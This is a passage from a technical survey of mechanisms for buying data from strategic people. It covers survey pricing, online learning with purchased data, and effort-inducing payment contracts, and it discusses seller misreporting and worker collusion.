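The buyer must know the distribution of costs to calculate any of these menus. Chen, Immorlica and colleagues suggest taking it from similar past surveys. Chen and Zheng designed a mechanism for a buyer who knows only the number of people n, the total budget B and an upper limit C on anyone's cost. People arrive one at a time in random order, and the buyer wants to estimate the average for these n people.

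When person i arrives, the buyer does the following:

1. List the costs that the previous i − 1 people reported, and add C to the list.
2. Treat the list as a complete population of i people, with a planned budget of B / (4√(n i)) per person.
3. Work out the best purchase probabilities for that population, along with the lowest payments that make honesty optimal.
4. Ask person i for their cost, round it up to the next cost on the list, and buy with the probability that goes with it.
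5. If the purchase goes through, divide the answer by that probability.

The first person's list contains only C, so the buyer offers C, possibly with a probability below 1. The buyer then adjusts the menu as the list grows. At the end, the buyer adds up the weighted answers and divides by n.

For the third step, Chen and Zheng use the simpler bound, as Roth and Schoenebeck did. They also have to handle virtual costs that do not always rise with the reported cost, which is common in a short list of reports. If three people report costs of 1, 10 and 11, the virtual costs are 1, 19 and 13, so the buyer would want to buy more often at 11 than at 10. Chen and Zheng replace the last two virtual costs with their average, 16, so that the buyer treats both people alike.

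### Why people report their costs honestly

The buyer calculates each person's menu from earlier reports before asking for theirs, so a person's report has no effect on their own menu. It does affect the menus of people who arrive later, but each person sells only once and has no reason to care. The argument would fail if people could return under another name, or if the first members of a family to arrive overstated their costs to get better offers for the rest.

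There are two problems with the more obvious approach of asking a few hundred people for their costs, buying nothing from them, and then using the best menu for everyone else. Chen and Zheng point out that these first people would have no reason to answer honestly, since their answers wouldn't affect what they received. Virtual costs are also hard to estimate from a sample, because they depend on the density of costs at each point. Where few people have costs near some value, a small error in the density changes the virtual cost a great deal. *From Welfare to Utility*, a 2026 paper on buying from sellers within a budget, still lists the number of cost samples a buyer needs as a question for future work.

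Standard methods for learning prices by trial and error do not fit well either. In slides for a 2019 talk, Chen and Zheng note that the buyer chooses among whole menus rather than single prices. There are far too many menus to try, and these methods' guarantees weaken as the number of options grows.

### How close it gets to the best menu

Chen and Zheng prove that the estimate is unbiased, that expected spending stays within B, and that the worst-case variance is at most

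16 × (V + 1/n + a smaller term)

Here V is the variance the best mechanism would achieve if the buyer knew all the costs from the start and one person with cost C were added to the group. The factor of 16 is the same for every distribution of costs and every number of people.

The buyer spends more on early arrivals because the proof's bound on the loss, relative to the best mechanism, is largest in the early rounds. If i people shared the whole budget B, the buyer could buy from each of them at least as often, on average, as when n people share it. Dividing a budget by k makes the loss in precision at most k times larger. So if the buyer plans to spend b dollars per person on a list of i people, the loss in that round is at most B/(i b) times that of the best mechanism. The sum of these ratios over all rounds is smallest when b is proportional to 1/√i. An equal budget for every round would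 give a bound that grows with the logarithm of n.

In the earlier example, 99% of 10,000 people have a cost of 1 dollar and 1% have a cost of 100 dollars. The buyer knows that no cost exceeds 100 dollars and can spend 2 dollars per person. The planned budget is 50 dollars for the first arrival, 5 for the hundredth and 0.50 for the last.

| Method | Worst-case variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
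| Best menu when the buyer knows the costs | about 1.0/n | 1.0 percentage point |
| Chen and Zheng's mechanism | about 4.3/n | 2.1 percentage points |
| 100 dollars to a random 2% of people | 49/n | 7.0 percentage points |
| Upper limit that the theorem guarantees | about 47/n | 6.9 percentage points |

The mechanism does far better than a flat price here, although the theorem alone would barely show it. It also spends only about half the budget, because its planned spending is capped at B/2 to leave a safety margin in case the people seen so far differ from those still to come.

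The mechanism does badly in the running example, which has 10,000 people, a budget of 7 dollars each and C equal to 8. Its worst-case variance is about 1/n, while offering 8 dollars to a random 7/8 of people would give 0.14/n. With such a generous budget there is little to learn, and the mechanism wastes money by budgeting only 1.75 dollars for the last arrival. It is useful when C is far above what most people would accept. Chen and Zheng leave open whether a better mechanism could reduce the factor of 16.

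The guarantee also depends on people answering in random order. If people with low costs answer first, the early lists will be misleading, and both the budget and the variance may turn out worse than guaranteed. The estimate stays unbiased in any order because the buyer always knows the purchase probabilities. Abernethy and colleagues' work on online learning does not require random order.

### Leaving out the most expensive people

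Chen and Zheng also examine when a biased estimate would be better, a question that Roth and Schoenebeck left open. They study it for confidence intervals, which are ranges calculated to contain the true mean with some chosen probability, such as 95%. A shorter interval is more informative.

Their buyer may ignore some people completely and count their answers as zero. If the buyer ignores 1% of the population, the estimate can be too low by at most one percentage point, so the buyer extends the top of the interval by that amount. The length is then

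2 × α × (standard deviation of the weighted answers) / √n + share of people ignored

where α depends on the chosen probability. Ignoring expensive people removes the largest weights and shrinks the first term, but it adds to the second. For a buyer who knows the distribution of costs, Chen and Zheng find a solution at most twice as long as the best possible interval. The buyer ignores everyone whose virtual cost is above a threshold and buys from the rest by the usual square-root rule.

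Take the population with costs of 1 and 100 dollars again, but suppose the buyer knows how common each is. To avoid bias, the buyer can make the same offers as before, 100 dollars to a random 1% of people and 1 dollar to everyone else. The alternative is to offer everyone 1 dollar and ignore those who refuse, which costs half as much. With α = 3, which is near the low end of Chen and Zheng's range for 95% confidence, their approximate formula for the worst-case length gives these results:

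| Number of people | Length without bias | Length when ignoring the expensive 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 8.5 percentage points | 7.0 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 2.7 percentage points | 2.9 percentage points |

Ignoring the expensive people gives a shorter interval up to about 62,000 people. Beyond that, the extra percentage point outweighs the reduction in noise. The buyer can use the same method to minimize the mean squared error by changing the relative weight of the two terms.

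Chen and Zheng also combine this idea with a method that learns costs as people arrive. The guarantee is much weaker, because the interval may be about 25 times as long as the best one, plus terms that shrink as n grows. Since a share lies between 0 and 100%, the guarantee is informative only if the best interval is shorter than four percentage points.

### What people reveal by stating a cost

These mechanisms use only the answers that the buyer purchases. Chen and Zheng leave two possible improvements as open problems. The first is to also predict the missing answers. In the running example, after a few hundred purchases the buyer would know that about 90% of people with a cost of 8 say yes, compared with 10% of those with a cost of 0, and could make a good guess about someone who reported a cost of 8 but did not sell. The second is to adjust the menu to the relationship between costs and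 answers seen in the purchases, instead of preparing for the worst possible one.

This gives people who care about privacy a reason to misreport their cost or not report it at all. Someone who reports a cost of 8 and makes no sale has given the buyer a good idea of their answer and received nothing for it. Chen and Zheng's proof of honesty does not cover such people, because it assumes that stating a cost is harmless. The same difficulty led to Ghosh and Roth's impossibility result. Replacing the question about costs with a menu helps only partly. In the running example, choosing the 4/5 chance at 8 dollars still places a person in the highest-cost group, while choosing 7.20 reveals only that their cost is not 8.

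## Buying data one point at a time for online learning

The buyers in the surveys above set their prices without considering what a person might answer. In online learning, a buyer can do better because the learner already has a prediction when the next contributor arrives, so the buyer can work out how much each possible data point would change it. Abernethy and colleagues use this to offer more for data that the current prediction fits badly, and their regret guarantees hold for any sequence of costs and data.

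### The protocol

In each of T rounds, the following happens:

1. The buyer posts a hypothesis h_t, which is the current prediction rule, and a price for every possible data point.
2. A contributor arrives with one data point and a private cost c_t between 0 and 1.
3. If the price for that data point covers the cost, the contributor sells. The buyer pays the posted price and learns both the data point and the cost. Otherwise the buyer learns only that the contributor refused.
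4. The buyer incurs the loss f_t(h_t) in either case.

The buyer's expected spending must stay within a budget B for every possible sequence of contributors. The expectation is over the buyer's random prices, so the buyer can still overspend in a single run.

Suppose a buyer wants to estimate the share of yeses in a population. The hypothesis is a number h between 0 and 1, and the loss is ½(h − y)², where y is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The slope of this loss is h − y. At h = 0.4, the slope has size 0.6 for a yes and 0.4 for a no, so a yes would move the estimate further. The buyer can therefore post a higher price for a yes than for a no.

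For a hypothesis with many components, such as the weights of an image classifier, the gradient replaces the slope. It gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its size Δ is the rate of that rise. Abernethy and colleagues assume that losses are convex, or bowl-shaped, and that Δ is at most 1.

### Learning from data that stays mostly unseen

The learner underneath the pricing scheme is a standard one called follow-the-regularized-leader. After each round, it picks the hypothesis that would have done best so far, with a penalty for straying too far from a default:

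h_{t+1} = the h that minimizes f_1(h) + … + f_t(h) + G(h)/η

The regularizer G is a penalty that keeps a few data points from causing large swings in the hypothesis. The learning rate η determines how strongly the learner responds to new data. A common special case is online gradient descent, which subtracts η times the latest gradient from the hypothesis.

This learner needs every loss function, but the buyer obtains only some of them. Abernethy and colleagues handle the missing ones with importance weighting, the online counterpart of the inverse-probability weighting used in surveys. If the buyer buys a data point that it had probability q_t of buying, the learner receives f_t/q_t. If the contributor refuses, the learner receives a function that is zero everywhere. On average the learner receives f_t, however costs are related to the data.

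Suppose the guess is 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the next contributor would answer yes. With free data, gradient descent would move the guess by 0.1 × 0.5, to 0.55. If the purchase probability is one half, the guess moves to 0.60 after a sale and stays at 0.50 after a refusal, so its average is 0.55.

The price of missing data is a more erratic path. Abernethy and colleagues prove that

expected regret ≤ β/η + 2η × E[Σ Δ_t² / q_t]

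where β is a constant that depends on the regularizer and the set of hypotheses. The term Δ²/q is the average square of the weighted gradient, which has size Δ/q after a sale and zero after a refusal. When the buyer sees everything, each q is 1, the sum is at most T, and a learning rate of about 1/√T gives the usual regret of order √T. More generally, the best learning rate makes the bound proportional to the square root of the sum. A buyer who collected a random 1% of the data would have a bound about ten times as large as one who collected all of it.

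### Which data to buy

The buyer must now choose purchase probabilities q that minimize Σ Δ²/q within the budget. Abernethy and colleagues first solve an easier version, in which the buyer sees each contributor's cost c and data beforehand and pays exactly that cost, so expected spending is Σ q c.

Raising q slightly lowers that data point's term in the sum at a rate of Δ²/q², and raises spending at a rate of c. At the optimum, the last cent must do equally good work everywhere, so Δ²/(q²c) has the same value for every data point the buyer does not purchase for certain. Calling that value K² gives

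q = min(1, Δ / (K√c))

A data point with twice the gradient is worth buying twice as often. The constant K is larger when money is tighter.

The square root of the cost also appeared in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, although with virtual costs. The square root does not depend on anyone being strategic, since *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) arrives at a similar rule for dividing a budget for human labels among several questions when all the costs are known.

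In reality the buyer sees neither the cost nor the data before making an offer. As in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, random prices get around this. For each possible data point, the buyer draws a price that is at least x with probability

Δ / (K√x), for x between Δ²/K² and 1

The buyer offers the highest price, 1, with probability Δ/K and never offers less than Δ²/K². If Δ is larger than K, the buyer always offers 1. A contributor with any cost c then sells with the probability the formula gives, even though the buyer does not know c.

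Let Δ = 0.5 and K = 2, as for the guess of 0.5 above. The price distribution is then the same one that the survey buyer used when costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a quarter of the offers at 1. A contributor with a cost of 0.25 sells with probability 0.5 / (2 × 0.5), or one half. The expected payment is

(Δ/K) × (2 − √c) = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

A buyer who could pay exactly the contributor's cost would spend 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average for the same chance of obtaining the data. The average price in a completed sale is 0.75, three times the contributor's cost.

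With this rule, the weighted gradient after a purchase has size Δ/q, which equals K√c whenever q is below 1. The step is then larger when the cost is higher, but its size does not depend on how badly the prediction fitted. A poor fit only makes the purchase more likely.

### What it costs to pay posted prices

How much regret the buyer ends up with depends mainly on whether the useful data is expensive. Abernethy and colleagues summarize this in one number,

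γ = the average of Δ√c over all rounds

which lies between 0 and 1. It is small if data is cheap or if the learner already predicts well. It can also be small when typical costs and typical gradients are both high, as long as they are high for different data points. In that case the buyer can pick up the informative data cheaply and skip most of the expensive data.

For a buyer who pays costs, setting K = Tγ/B keeps spending within the budget. The sum Σ Δ²/q is then about K × Tγ = T²γ²/B, and regret is of order

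(T/√B) × γ

or √T if that is larger, since even free data leaves that much regret.

A buyer who pays posted prices has to set K higher. Expected spending per round is at most (Δ/K)(2 − √c), so staying within the budget takes K = (T/B)(2γmax − γ), where γmax is the average of Δ alone, the value γ would have if everyone's cost were 1. Regret is now of order

(T/√B) × √(γ × γmax)

Abernethy and colleagues call the difference between the two formulas the "price of strategic behavior". Suppose every contributor has Δ = 0.5 and a cost of 0.25, and the buyer can spend 0.125 per round. If the buyer pays each contributor's cost, K is 2 and the buyer obtains half of the data. With posted prices, K has to be 6 and the buyer obtains a sixth. This makes the sum Σ Δ²/q three times as large and the regret bound about 1.7 times as large.

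In both cases, regret per round can fall to zero even if the buyer sees a vanishing share of the data. Suppose a million contributors each have a cost of 1 and the budget is 10,000. The buyer sees 1% of the data and has regret of order 10,000, or about 0.01 per round. The earlier learner that always offered 4 dollars had regret proportional to T.

The distribution of prices is optimal only when the buyer pays each contributor's cost rather than the posted price. Abernethy and colleagues also use it when the buyer pays the posted price, because they could not solve for the optimal distribution in that setting. Roth and Schoenebeck could solve for the optimal distribution because they assumed that the distribution of costs was known. Abernethy and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches for a buyer who knows the distribution of costs but not how costs relate to the data.

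### The two coins

No purchasing rule can do much better than (T/√B)γ. The proof uses a coin that lands heads with probability either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. In each round, the learner predicts heads or tails and loses 1 if it is wrong. A contributor with a cost of 1 holds the outcome of the flip.

Telling the two coins apart takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, and a budget of B buys about B flips. If ε is about 1/√B, the buyer cannot reliably tell which coin it is. Predicting the wrong side adds 2ε to the average loss per round, so regret is of order Tε = T/√B.

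Refusals complicate the argument because the buyer can learn data from them without paying. If the buyer offers 1 for heads and nothing for tails, a refusal means the flip was tails. But when ε is below 1/6, any pair of offers that can reveal the flip leads to a purchase at least a third of the time, so the buyer learns at most 3B flips on average. With probability at least 5/6, the buyer learns no more than 18B flips, so refusals change only the constant.

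To get the bound for smaller values of γ, Abernethy and colleagues add free but useless data points, on which both predictions do equally badly. If these points make up a share 1 − γ of the rounds, only the other γT rounds matter, and regret is of order γT/√B.

This lower bound matches the upper bound for a buyer who pays costs. For posted prices, a gap remains because the upper bound has √(γ × γmax) in place of γ. Abernethy and colleagues name closing this gap as the most immediate open problem in their paper. Their coin example cannot resolve the problem because all of its useful data costs 1, so γ equals γmax and the two bounds agree.

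A different arrangement of the coins, not in the paper, suggests that the upper bound is the right one. Suppose 1% of contributors have a cost of 1 and hold flips of the biased coin. The other 99% have a cost of 0 and hold flips of a fair coin, which carry no information about the bias. Everyone in the second group would accept any offer that someone in the first would accept, and the buyer cannot tell the groups apart beforehand. So of the roughly B flips the buyer can afford at a price of 1, only about B/100 come from the biased coin.

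With so few informative flips, the buyer cannot detect a bias smaller than about 1/√(B/100) = 10/√B. A wrong prediction matters only in the 1% of rounds with the biased coin, so regret is of order 0.01T × 10/√B = 0.1 × T/√B. The factor of 0.1 matches √(γ × γmax), since γ is 0.01 and γmax is 1. The two also match for any share other than 1%, provided the budget buys at least a few informative flips. A buyer who could pay each seller's cost would spend the whole budget on the biased coin and have regret of order 0.01 × T/√B. If this reasoning holds in full detail, the extra regret arises because costs are private, and a better distribution of prices would not remove it.

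### From regret to prediction error

Many buyers only want a good predictor at the end, regardless of the loss during learning. If the data points are independent draws from one distribution, such a buyer can run the same mechanism and use the average of the hypotheses h_1, …, h_T as the final predictor.

This works because the learner chose each h_t before data point t arrived, so the loss in that round was a fair test on new data. Low regret means the hypotheses did nearly as well on these tests as the best fixed one, and for convex losses their average does at least as well as they do on average. The final predictor's expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most the regret divided by T, which is of order

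√(γ × γmax) / √B

or 1/√T if that is larger. In ordinary learning theory, excess error falls with one over the square root of the sample size. Here money plays that role, so halving the excess error takes four times the budget. Beyond a certain budget, the number of contributors becomes the limit and extra money no longer helps.

The data points have to come from a fixed distribution, but the costs can still be arbitrary, even chosen to be as bad as possible for the buyer.

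### What the buyer has to know in advance

The buyer needs γ and γmax to choose K and η, but both depend on costs and gradients that the buyer has not seen yet. Estimates within a constant factor are enough to achieve the stated order of regret. The mechanism overspends if K is too low, and it spends less than the budget and loses some accuracy if K is too high.

A buyer who knows less can still get a weaker guarantee. The comparison below assumes that half of the contributors have a cost of 0 and the other half a cost of 0.64, and that every gradient has size 0.2. Regret is of order T/√B times the factor shown.

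| What the buyer knows | Factor | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| γ and γmax | √(γ × γmax) | 0.13 |
| γ only | √γ | 0.28 |
| The average of √c | the square root of that average | 0.63 |
| The average cost | the fourth root of that average | 0.75 |

Since regret falls with √B, a buyer who knew only the average cost (last row) would need about 35 times the budget to get the same guarantee as one who knew both γ and γmax (first row). Much of this difference arises because the average cost contains no information about gradients, so the last guarantee has to allow for gradients of size 1.

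In practice, the buyer can adjust K along the way, raising it if money is running out too quickly for the number of contributors still to come. Abernethy and colleagues adjust K using the rate of spending and an estimate of γ from the purchases so far, and they report that this works well in simulations. They do not prove a regret bound for this approach, and they leave open whether any mechanism can achieve the same bounds without prior knowledge.

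### Learning each seller's cost

As in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, the buyer needs to know each seller's cost to calculate the weights. The simplest procedure is to ask after the sale, when sellers have no reason to lie but also no reason to be accurate. Inaccurate answers do more harm here than in the survey, where people name their cost before the buyer draws a price and a misstated cost usually causes no bias. If the buyer asks only after the sale, the real cost determines the chance of a sale but the reported cost determines the weight, so a misstated cost can make the weight wrong.

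For example, sellers might repeat the price they were offered. With Δ = 0.5 and K = 2, someone with a cost of 1 would still count once on average, but someone with a cost of 0.25 would count about 1.7 times, so people with low costs would again be overrepresented.

Abernethy and colleagues describe two remedies. A trusted intermediary, such as a hospital, can collect the cost and the data first, then carry out the sale only if the buyer's price covers the cost. Alternatively, contributors can submit a cryptographic hash of their cost before seeing any price. The hash conceals the number but lets the buyer check later that the contributor has not changed it. In both versions, stating the real cost is strictly better than lying.

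Neither remedy helps against false data unless the intermediary also verifies the records. False data is a bigger problem when prices depend on the data than it is in Roth and Schoenebeck's survey, where a yes and a no earn the same. If the current guess is 0.4 and K is 2, the average offer is 0.51 for a yes and 0.36 for a no, so a contributor who could make up an answer would say yes. Above 0.5, a no earns more, so invented answers would tend to pull the guess towards one half.

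### Handwritten digits

Abernethy and colleagues tried the mechanism on images of handwritten digits. The learner had to separate 8s and 9s from 1s and 4s, with 8,503 training examples. They compared three purchasing rules, all with the same gradient-descent learner:

- a baseline with no budget limit, which bought every image
- a naive rule that offered a price of 1 to everyone until the money ran out
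- their own mechanism, which started with K at 0 and adjusted it along the way without any prior knowledge of costs

In one experiment, costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, independently of the images. In another, 20% of images had a cost of 1 and the rest were free. The expensive images were chosen at random in one version of this second experiment. In the other version, they were all 4s and 9s, which look alike but belong to opposite categories. This version has the larger γ.

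The baseline and the naive rule each performed the same in both versions, as expected, because neither rule's purchases depend on which images are expensive. The error rates appear only in graphs, as averages over 4,000 runs for the first experiment and 2,000 for the second, with standard errors of at most 0.0004.

By a rough calculation, the mechanism should have a much larger advantage over the naive rule when most images are free than when costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Suppose all gradients have the same size and the buyer offers 5% of contributors a price of 1 and the others lower prices set by the formula. If 80% of the images are free, the mechanism buys about 6,900 of the 8,503 images for about 750, while the naive rule buys 750 images for the same money. If costs are spread evenly, the mechanism buys about one and a half times as many images as the naive rule on a small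 budget.

The 6,900 images would include only about 85 of the 1,700 expensive ones, and each of those 85 would count twenty times. If the expensive images are chosen at random, the free ones still include plenty of every digit. If the expensive images are all 4s and 9s, the learner gets fewer of the images it most needs, and the large weights make its updates more erratic.

The learner's loss function gives the mechanism another advantage over the naive rule. Abernethy and colleagues used the hinge loss, which is zero for any image far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Such an image has a gradient of zero, so the mechanism offers nothing for it, while the naive rule pays full price. As the classifier improves, the buyer can therefore concentrate its spending on images near the boundary or on the wrong side.

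The experiment is a test of the learning and pricing rules only. The costs were artificial, and no actual person decided whether to sell.

### Sellers who come back

Abernethy and colleagues, like Chen and Zheng, assume that each contributor sells only once. That assumption fails when a buyer deals with the same suppliers repeatedly. *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026) studies a platform that chooses among a fixed group of suppliers in every round. Each supplier states a cost once, at the start, and the platform has to learn how valuable each supplier is in different circumstances. The paper's main example is an electricity operator buying reserve capacity, but a firm that regularly buys from several data vendors faces much the same problem.

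The difficulty is that a supplier's stated cost affects how often the platform tries that supplier, and therefore what the platform learns. Even if the payment in each round would make honesty optimal on its own, a supplier might gain by influencing this learning. Chen and colleagues offer two solutions:

- The platform first tries all suppliers for a fixed period, whatever costs they stated, and pays each the maximum price. It then stops learning and uses the resulting estimates for good. Honesty is a dominant strategy, but regret is of order T^(2/3).
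- The platform uses a shorter trial period to fix the payments but keeps learning whom to choose. Regret falls to order √T if suppliers are honest. Under an additional condition, the most a supplier can gain by lying is of order T^(−1/4) per round.

They also prove that no mechanism that fixes its payment estimates after a trial period can avoid this tradeoff. In a simulation with three suppliers and a million rounds, regret was about 5,235 for the first method and 528 for the second with honest suppliers. When the researchers searched for profitable lies at 50,000 rounds, the second method's average regret rose from 370 to 804, though with a standard error of 324. From 200,000 rounds on, lying made almost no difference.

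These figures are not comparable with Abernethy and colleagues' bounds. The platform has no budget, and its regret measures the value society loses, so a payment to a supplier does not count as a loss.

### Buying labels or better measurements

In *QueryMarket* (2026), Huang and Pinson consider a buyer who sees a data point's features for free and pays only for its label. In their solar power example, the label is the amount of power generated. The buyer bids based on how much they estimate the label would reduce the uncertainty of a regression. They purchase the label if the features are unusual enough and the bid covers the seller's asking price.

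Huang and Pinson test two payment rules, under which the seller receives either the asking price or the buyer's own bid. Their method achieved a better long-run tradeoff between error and spending in the solar forecasts under both rules. Across the experiments overall, it did especially well when the buyer paid the asking price. But they do not analyse whether sellers would ask for their real cost. When the buyer pays the asking price, a seller who can estimate the bid should ask for that amount. Paying the bid removes this incentive within a single sale, because the asking price no longer affects the payment.

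Their buyer also does not weight labels by purchase probability. This is harmless if asking prices are unrelated to the labels once the features are known. But if solar plants with unusually low output asked higher prices, the buyer would buy too few of their labels and forecast too much power, a bias that importance weighting is meant to prevent.

A buyer may also be able to pay for more accurate data. *Trading-Off Payments and Accuracy in Online Classification with Paid Stochastic Experts* (Van der Hoeven, Pike-Burke and colleagues, 2023) studies experts whose chance of being right depends on their pay in a way the learner does not know. Over T rounds, the total of mistakes and payments under the paper's algorithm exceeds the best possible total by order √T, up to a logarithmic factor.

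In *Online Linear Regression with Paid Stochastic Features* (Merlis, Jang and Cesa-Bianchi, 2026), the learner can pay for less noisy measurements. If the learner knows how much noise each payment removes, it can use data bought at one payment level to evaluate all the others, and regret is of order √T. Otherwise, it has to try different levels, and regret rises to order T^(2/3). Merlis and colleagues prove that both rates are the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

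In both models, the learner's payment determines the accuracy it gets. Contributors do not choose how hard to work, and they have no private costs to misreport.

Abernethy and colleagues' main mechanism keeps K constant, so the purchase probability for a given gradient and cost stays the same throughout the stream. In *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*, Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) study when in a stream a learner should pay for labels, given either a limited number of labels or a fixed cost per label. They propose a simple schedule and compare it with other rules on synthetic data and medical images. Their labels all cost the same, so they do not need to handle sellers who hide their costs.

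## Paying workers whose effort cannot be seen

Cai and colleagues prove that a buyer who cannot see workers' effort, but knows how much accuracy it would produce, can get exactly the effort the buyer wants from each worker and pay no more than that effort costs the worker. Buyers in the earlier surveys had to pay many contributors more than their cost.

### Effort and accuracy

In the model, the buyer asks each worker for a number, such as the travel time on a road. A worker who makes an effort e returns the true value plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ(e)². Different workers' errors are independent. Effort is measured in money, so an effort of 2 costs the worker 2. More effort lowers σ, but with diminishing returns. Workers maximize their expected payment minus their effort. They cannot alter the reading they get, so they choose only how much effort to make.

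The buyer knows each worker's σ and wants to minimize

error + η × payments

where the error is the mean squared error of the estimate and η is the weight on money. Since nobody will work for less than their effort costs, the buyer cannot do better than the minimum of error + η × total effort. To reach that minimum, it would seem that the buyer must be able to dictate everyone's effort and reimburse them exactly.

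Suppose five workers measure the same quantity, with σ² = 1/e and η = 0.01. This variance fits a worker who takes e measurements, each with a cost of 1 and a variance of 1, and reports their average. If all five make the same effort, the average of their reports has a variance of 1/E, where E is their total effort. The sum 1/E + 0.01 × E is smallest when E is 10, so each worker should make an effort of 2. The error is then 0.1, and adding 0.01 × 10 for the payments gives 0.2.

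### A payment based on the other workers

A flat fee of 2 would cover each worker's effort but give them no reason to make it. The buyer would like to deduct money for readings far from the truth, but never learns the truth. Cai and colleagues use the other workers' readings instead. The buyer leaves out one worker's reading y, estimates from the rest what it should have been, and pays

c − d × (y − leave-one-out estimate)²

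The worker's error is independent of the others' errors, so the expected squared gap is σ(e)² + v, where v is the mean squared error of the leave-one-out estimate. The worker's expected gain is therefore

c − d × (σ(e)² + v) − e

A little more effort costs the worker e and reduces the deduction by d times the fall in variance. The two balance at the effort the buyer wants if

d = −1 / (2 σ(e) σ′(e))

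where 2σ(e)σ′(e) is the slope of the variance. The buyer then chooses c so that the worker's expected gain is zero:

c = d × (σ(e)² + v) + e

In the example, the variance 1/e has slope −1/e², so d = e² = 4 at e = 2. Each reading then has a variance of 0.5 and the average of the other four has a variance of 0.125, so c = 4 × 0.625 + 2 = 4.5. A worker who exerts effort e expects to gain 4 − 4/e − e, which is 0 when e = 2 and −1 when e is 1 or 4.

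The other workers' efforts affect only v, which this worker cannot change, so an effort of 2 is best whatever the others do. Because σ is convex, no other effort is equally good, which makes 2 the unique dominant strategy. But to accept the contract, the worker needs to trust the others to work hard enough. If the other four made an effort of only 1, v would rise to 0.25 and the worker would expect to lose 0.50 even at the best effort.

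A noisy leave-one-out estimate does not raise the buyer's average payment, because c rises to offset the larger deduction. But it makes each worker's pay vary more.

### Which estimates qualify

The method works for any estimator whose expected squared error depends only on the points where workers take readings, the points where the buyer needs predictions and the variances of the readings. If the error also depended on the unknown function, the buyer could not calculate c. Linear, polynomial and finite-dimensional kernel regression all qualify.

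Ridge regression, which shrinks its coefficients towards zero, has a bias that depends on the unknown function. Cai and colleagues' payment scheme can still cover it if the measurement points are fixed in advance. The bias is then the same however hard the workers try, and the buyer adds a term to the payment that cancels the effect of the bias on their pay.

The estimator must also work after the buyer removes one reading. A mean therefore needs at least two workers. With one worker, the payment could depend only on that worker's own report, and they would make the least effort possible. A straight line needs at least three workers, because two readings must remain. If the buyer later observes the true value at some point, that value can serve as an extra reading with no error, which removes this requirement.

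In the example, two workers are enough to reach the same error with the same total effort, if each makes an effort of 5, with d = 25 and c = 15. But if errors follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation of a worker's pay would be 2.8 times its average, compared with 1.8 times for five workers.

The payments are easy to calculate once the buyer has a plan for who measures what and how hard they should work. Finding the best plan can be difficult. It includes a version of optimal experimental design, the problem of choosing where to measure, that is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Cai and colleagues offer two ways around this:

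- The buyer can use an approximate plan. The payments make workers carry out any feasible plan, so if its total of error and weighted effort is 10% above the minimum, the buyer's total is also 10% above the minimum.
- If the measurement points are fixed and the buyer only has to assign them, the problem is easy for estimators whose error is a weighted sum of the workers' variances. The buyer works out the best effort for each pairing of a worker and a point, then uses a standard matching algorithm to find the cheapest assignment.

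A buyer with a fixed budget can choose the plan with the smallest error among those whose total effort fits the budget, then use the same payments. With a budget of 5 in the example, each worker makes an effort of 1 and the error is 0.2.

### When workers owe the buyer money

The payment of 4.5 − 4 × (gap)² is negative whenever a reading is more than about 1.06 from the average of the others. If errors are normally distributed, a worker who makes the full effort has an 18% chance of a negative payment. A gap of 2 would cost the worker 11.50.

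Few workers would accept such a contract, but waiving negative payments would undo the incentive. If the other four still made an effort of 2, the fifth worker's best effort would fall to about 0.8, and they would still receive about 2 on average. The buyer could instead raise c, which would not change the workers' effort. To reduce the chance of a negative payment to 1%, c would have to be about 16.60, and the buyer would then pay about 14 on average for an effort that costs the worker 2.

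Settling accounts over several tasks is cheaper. If the buyer adds up a worker's payments over ten separate tasks, the chance of a negative total falls to about 5.5%, and over twenty to about 1.5%. Farokhi, Shames and Cantoni (2015), in *Budget-Constrained Contract Design for Effort-Averse Sensors in Averaging Based Estimation*, note that it is reasonable to assume workers care only about average pay if they supply several readings. They compare each reading with the average of all readings, including the worker's own. For a mean, this is the same payment with a different constant, because with five workers a reading's gap to the overall average is always four fifths of its gap to the others' average.

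Another option, when workers come back, is to use the leave-one-out comparison to decide who gets more work. Liu and Chen, in *A Bandit Framework for Strategic Regression*, combine this with a fixed fee slightly above the cost of effort, so no worker owes money. The tradeoff is that exerting the desired effort is only an approximate equilibrium.

### When the buyer misjudges a worker's skill

The buyer in the example assumes that every worker's readings have a variance of 1/e. A less skilled worker, with a variance of 2/e, would expect to lose 1.66 even at their best effort of 2.83, so they would decline. A more skilled worker, with a variance of 0.5/e, would choose an effort of 1.41 and expect to gain 1.17.

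Asking workers how skilled they are does not help, because a skilled worker gains by claiming to be average. Skill is a private cost, so the buyer again has to pay some workers more than their effort costs. Cai and colleagues' result therefore depends on effort being the only thing the buyer cannot see.

### Agreeing on a number

The payments also depend on workers reporting what they measured. If they can report anything, all five could agree to report 50 without measuring. Every gap would be zero, so each would receive the full 4.50. The buyer would pay 22.50 instead of the expected 10 and learn nothing.

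The agreement is an equilibrium because no single worker would gain by breaking it. It also pays workers much better than honest effort, which has an expected gain of zero. Workers might not even need to communicate if there is an obvious number to report, such as last year's figure.

One honest worker does little to prevent this. If four workers report 50 and an honest fifth measures and reports 53, the fifth owes the buyer 31.50. The other four still receive 2.25 each, because the honest report has only a quarter of the weight in the average used to judge each of them.

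Farokhi and colleagues acknowledge that their payments do not rule out collusion. Their analysis also requires workers to report without seeing each other's readings or the buyer's estimate. Dasgupta and Ghosh remove the gain from such collusion on yes-or-no questions by comparing workers' answers across several tasks.

### When workers also misreport their accuracy

A worker who already has some idea of the answer can manipulate the payment without help from the others. Suppose everyone knows beforehand that the true value is normally distributed around 0 with a variance of 1. Four workers act as planned, but the fifth makes an effort of only 1, which gives a reading with a variance of 1. The fifth worker's best guess is halfway between the reading and 0, with a mean squared error of 0.5. Reporting that guess brings an expected payment of 4.5 − 4 × 0.625 = 2, for a gain of 1. If everyone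 did this, the buyer's estimate would be pulled halfway towards 0.

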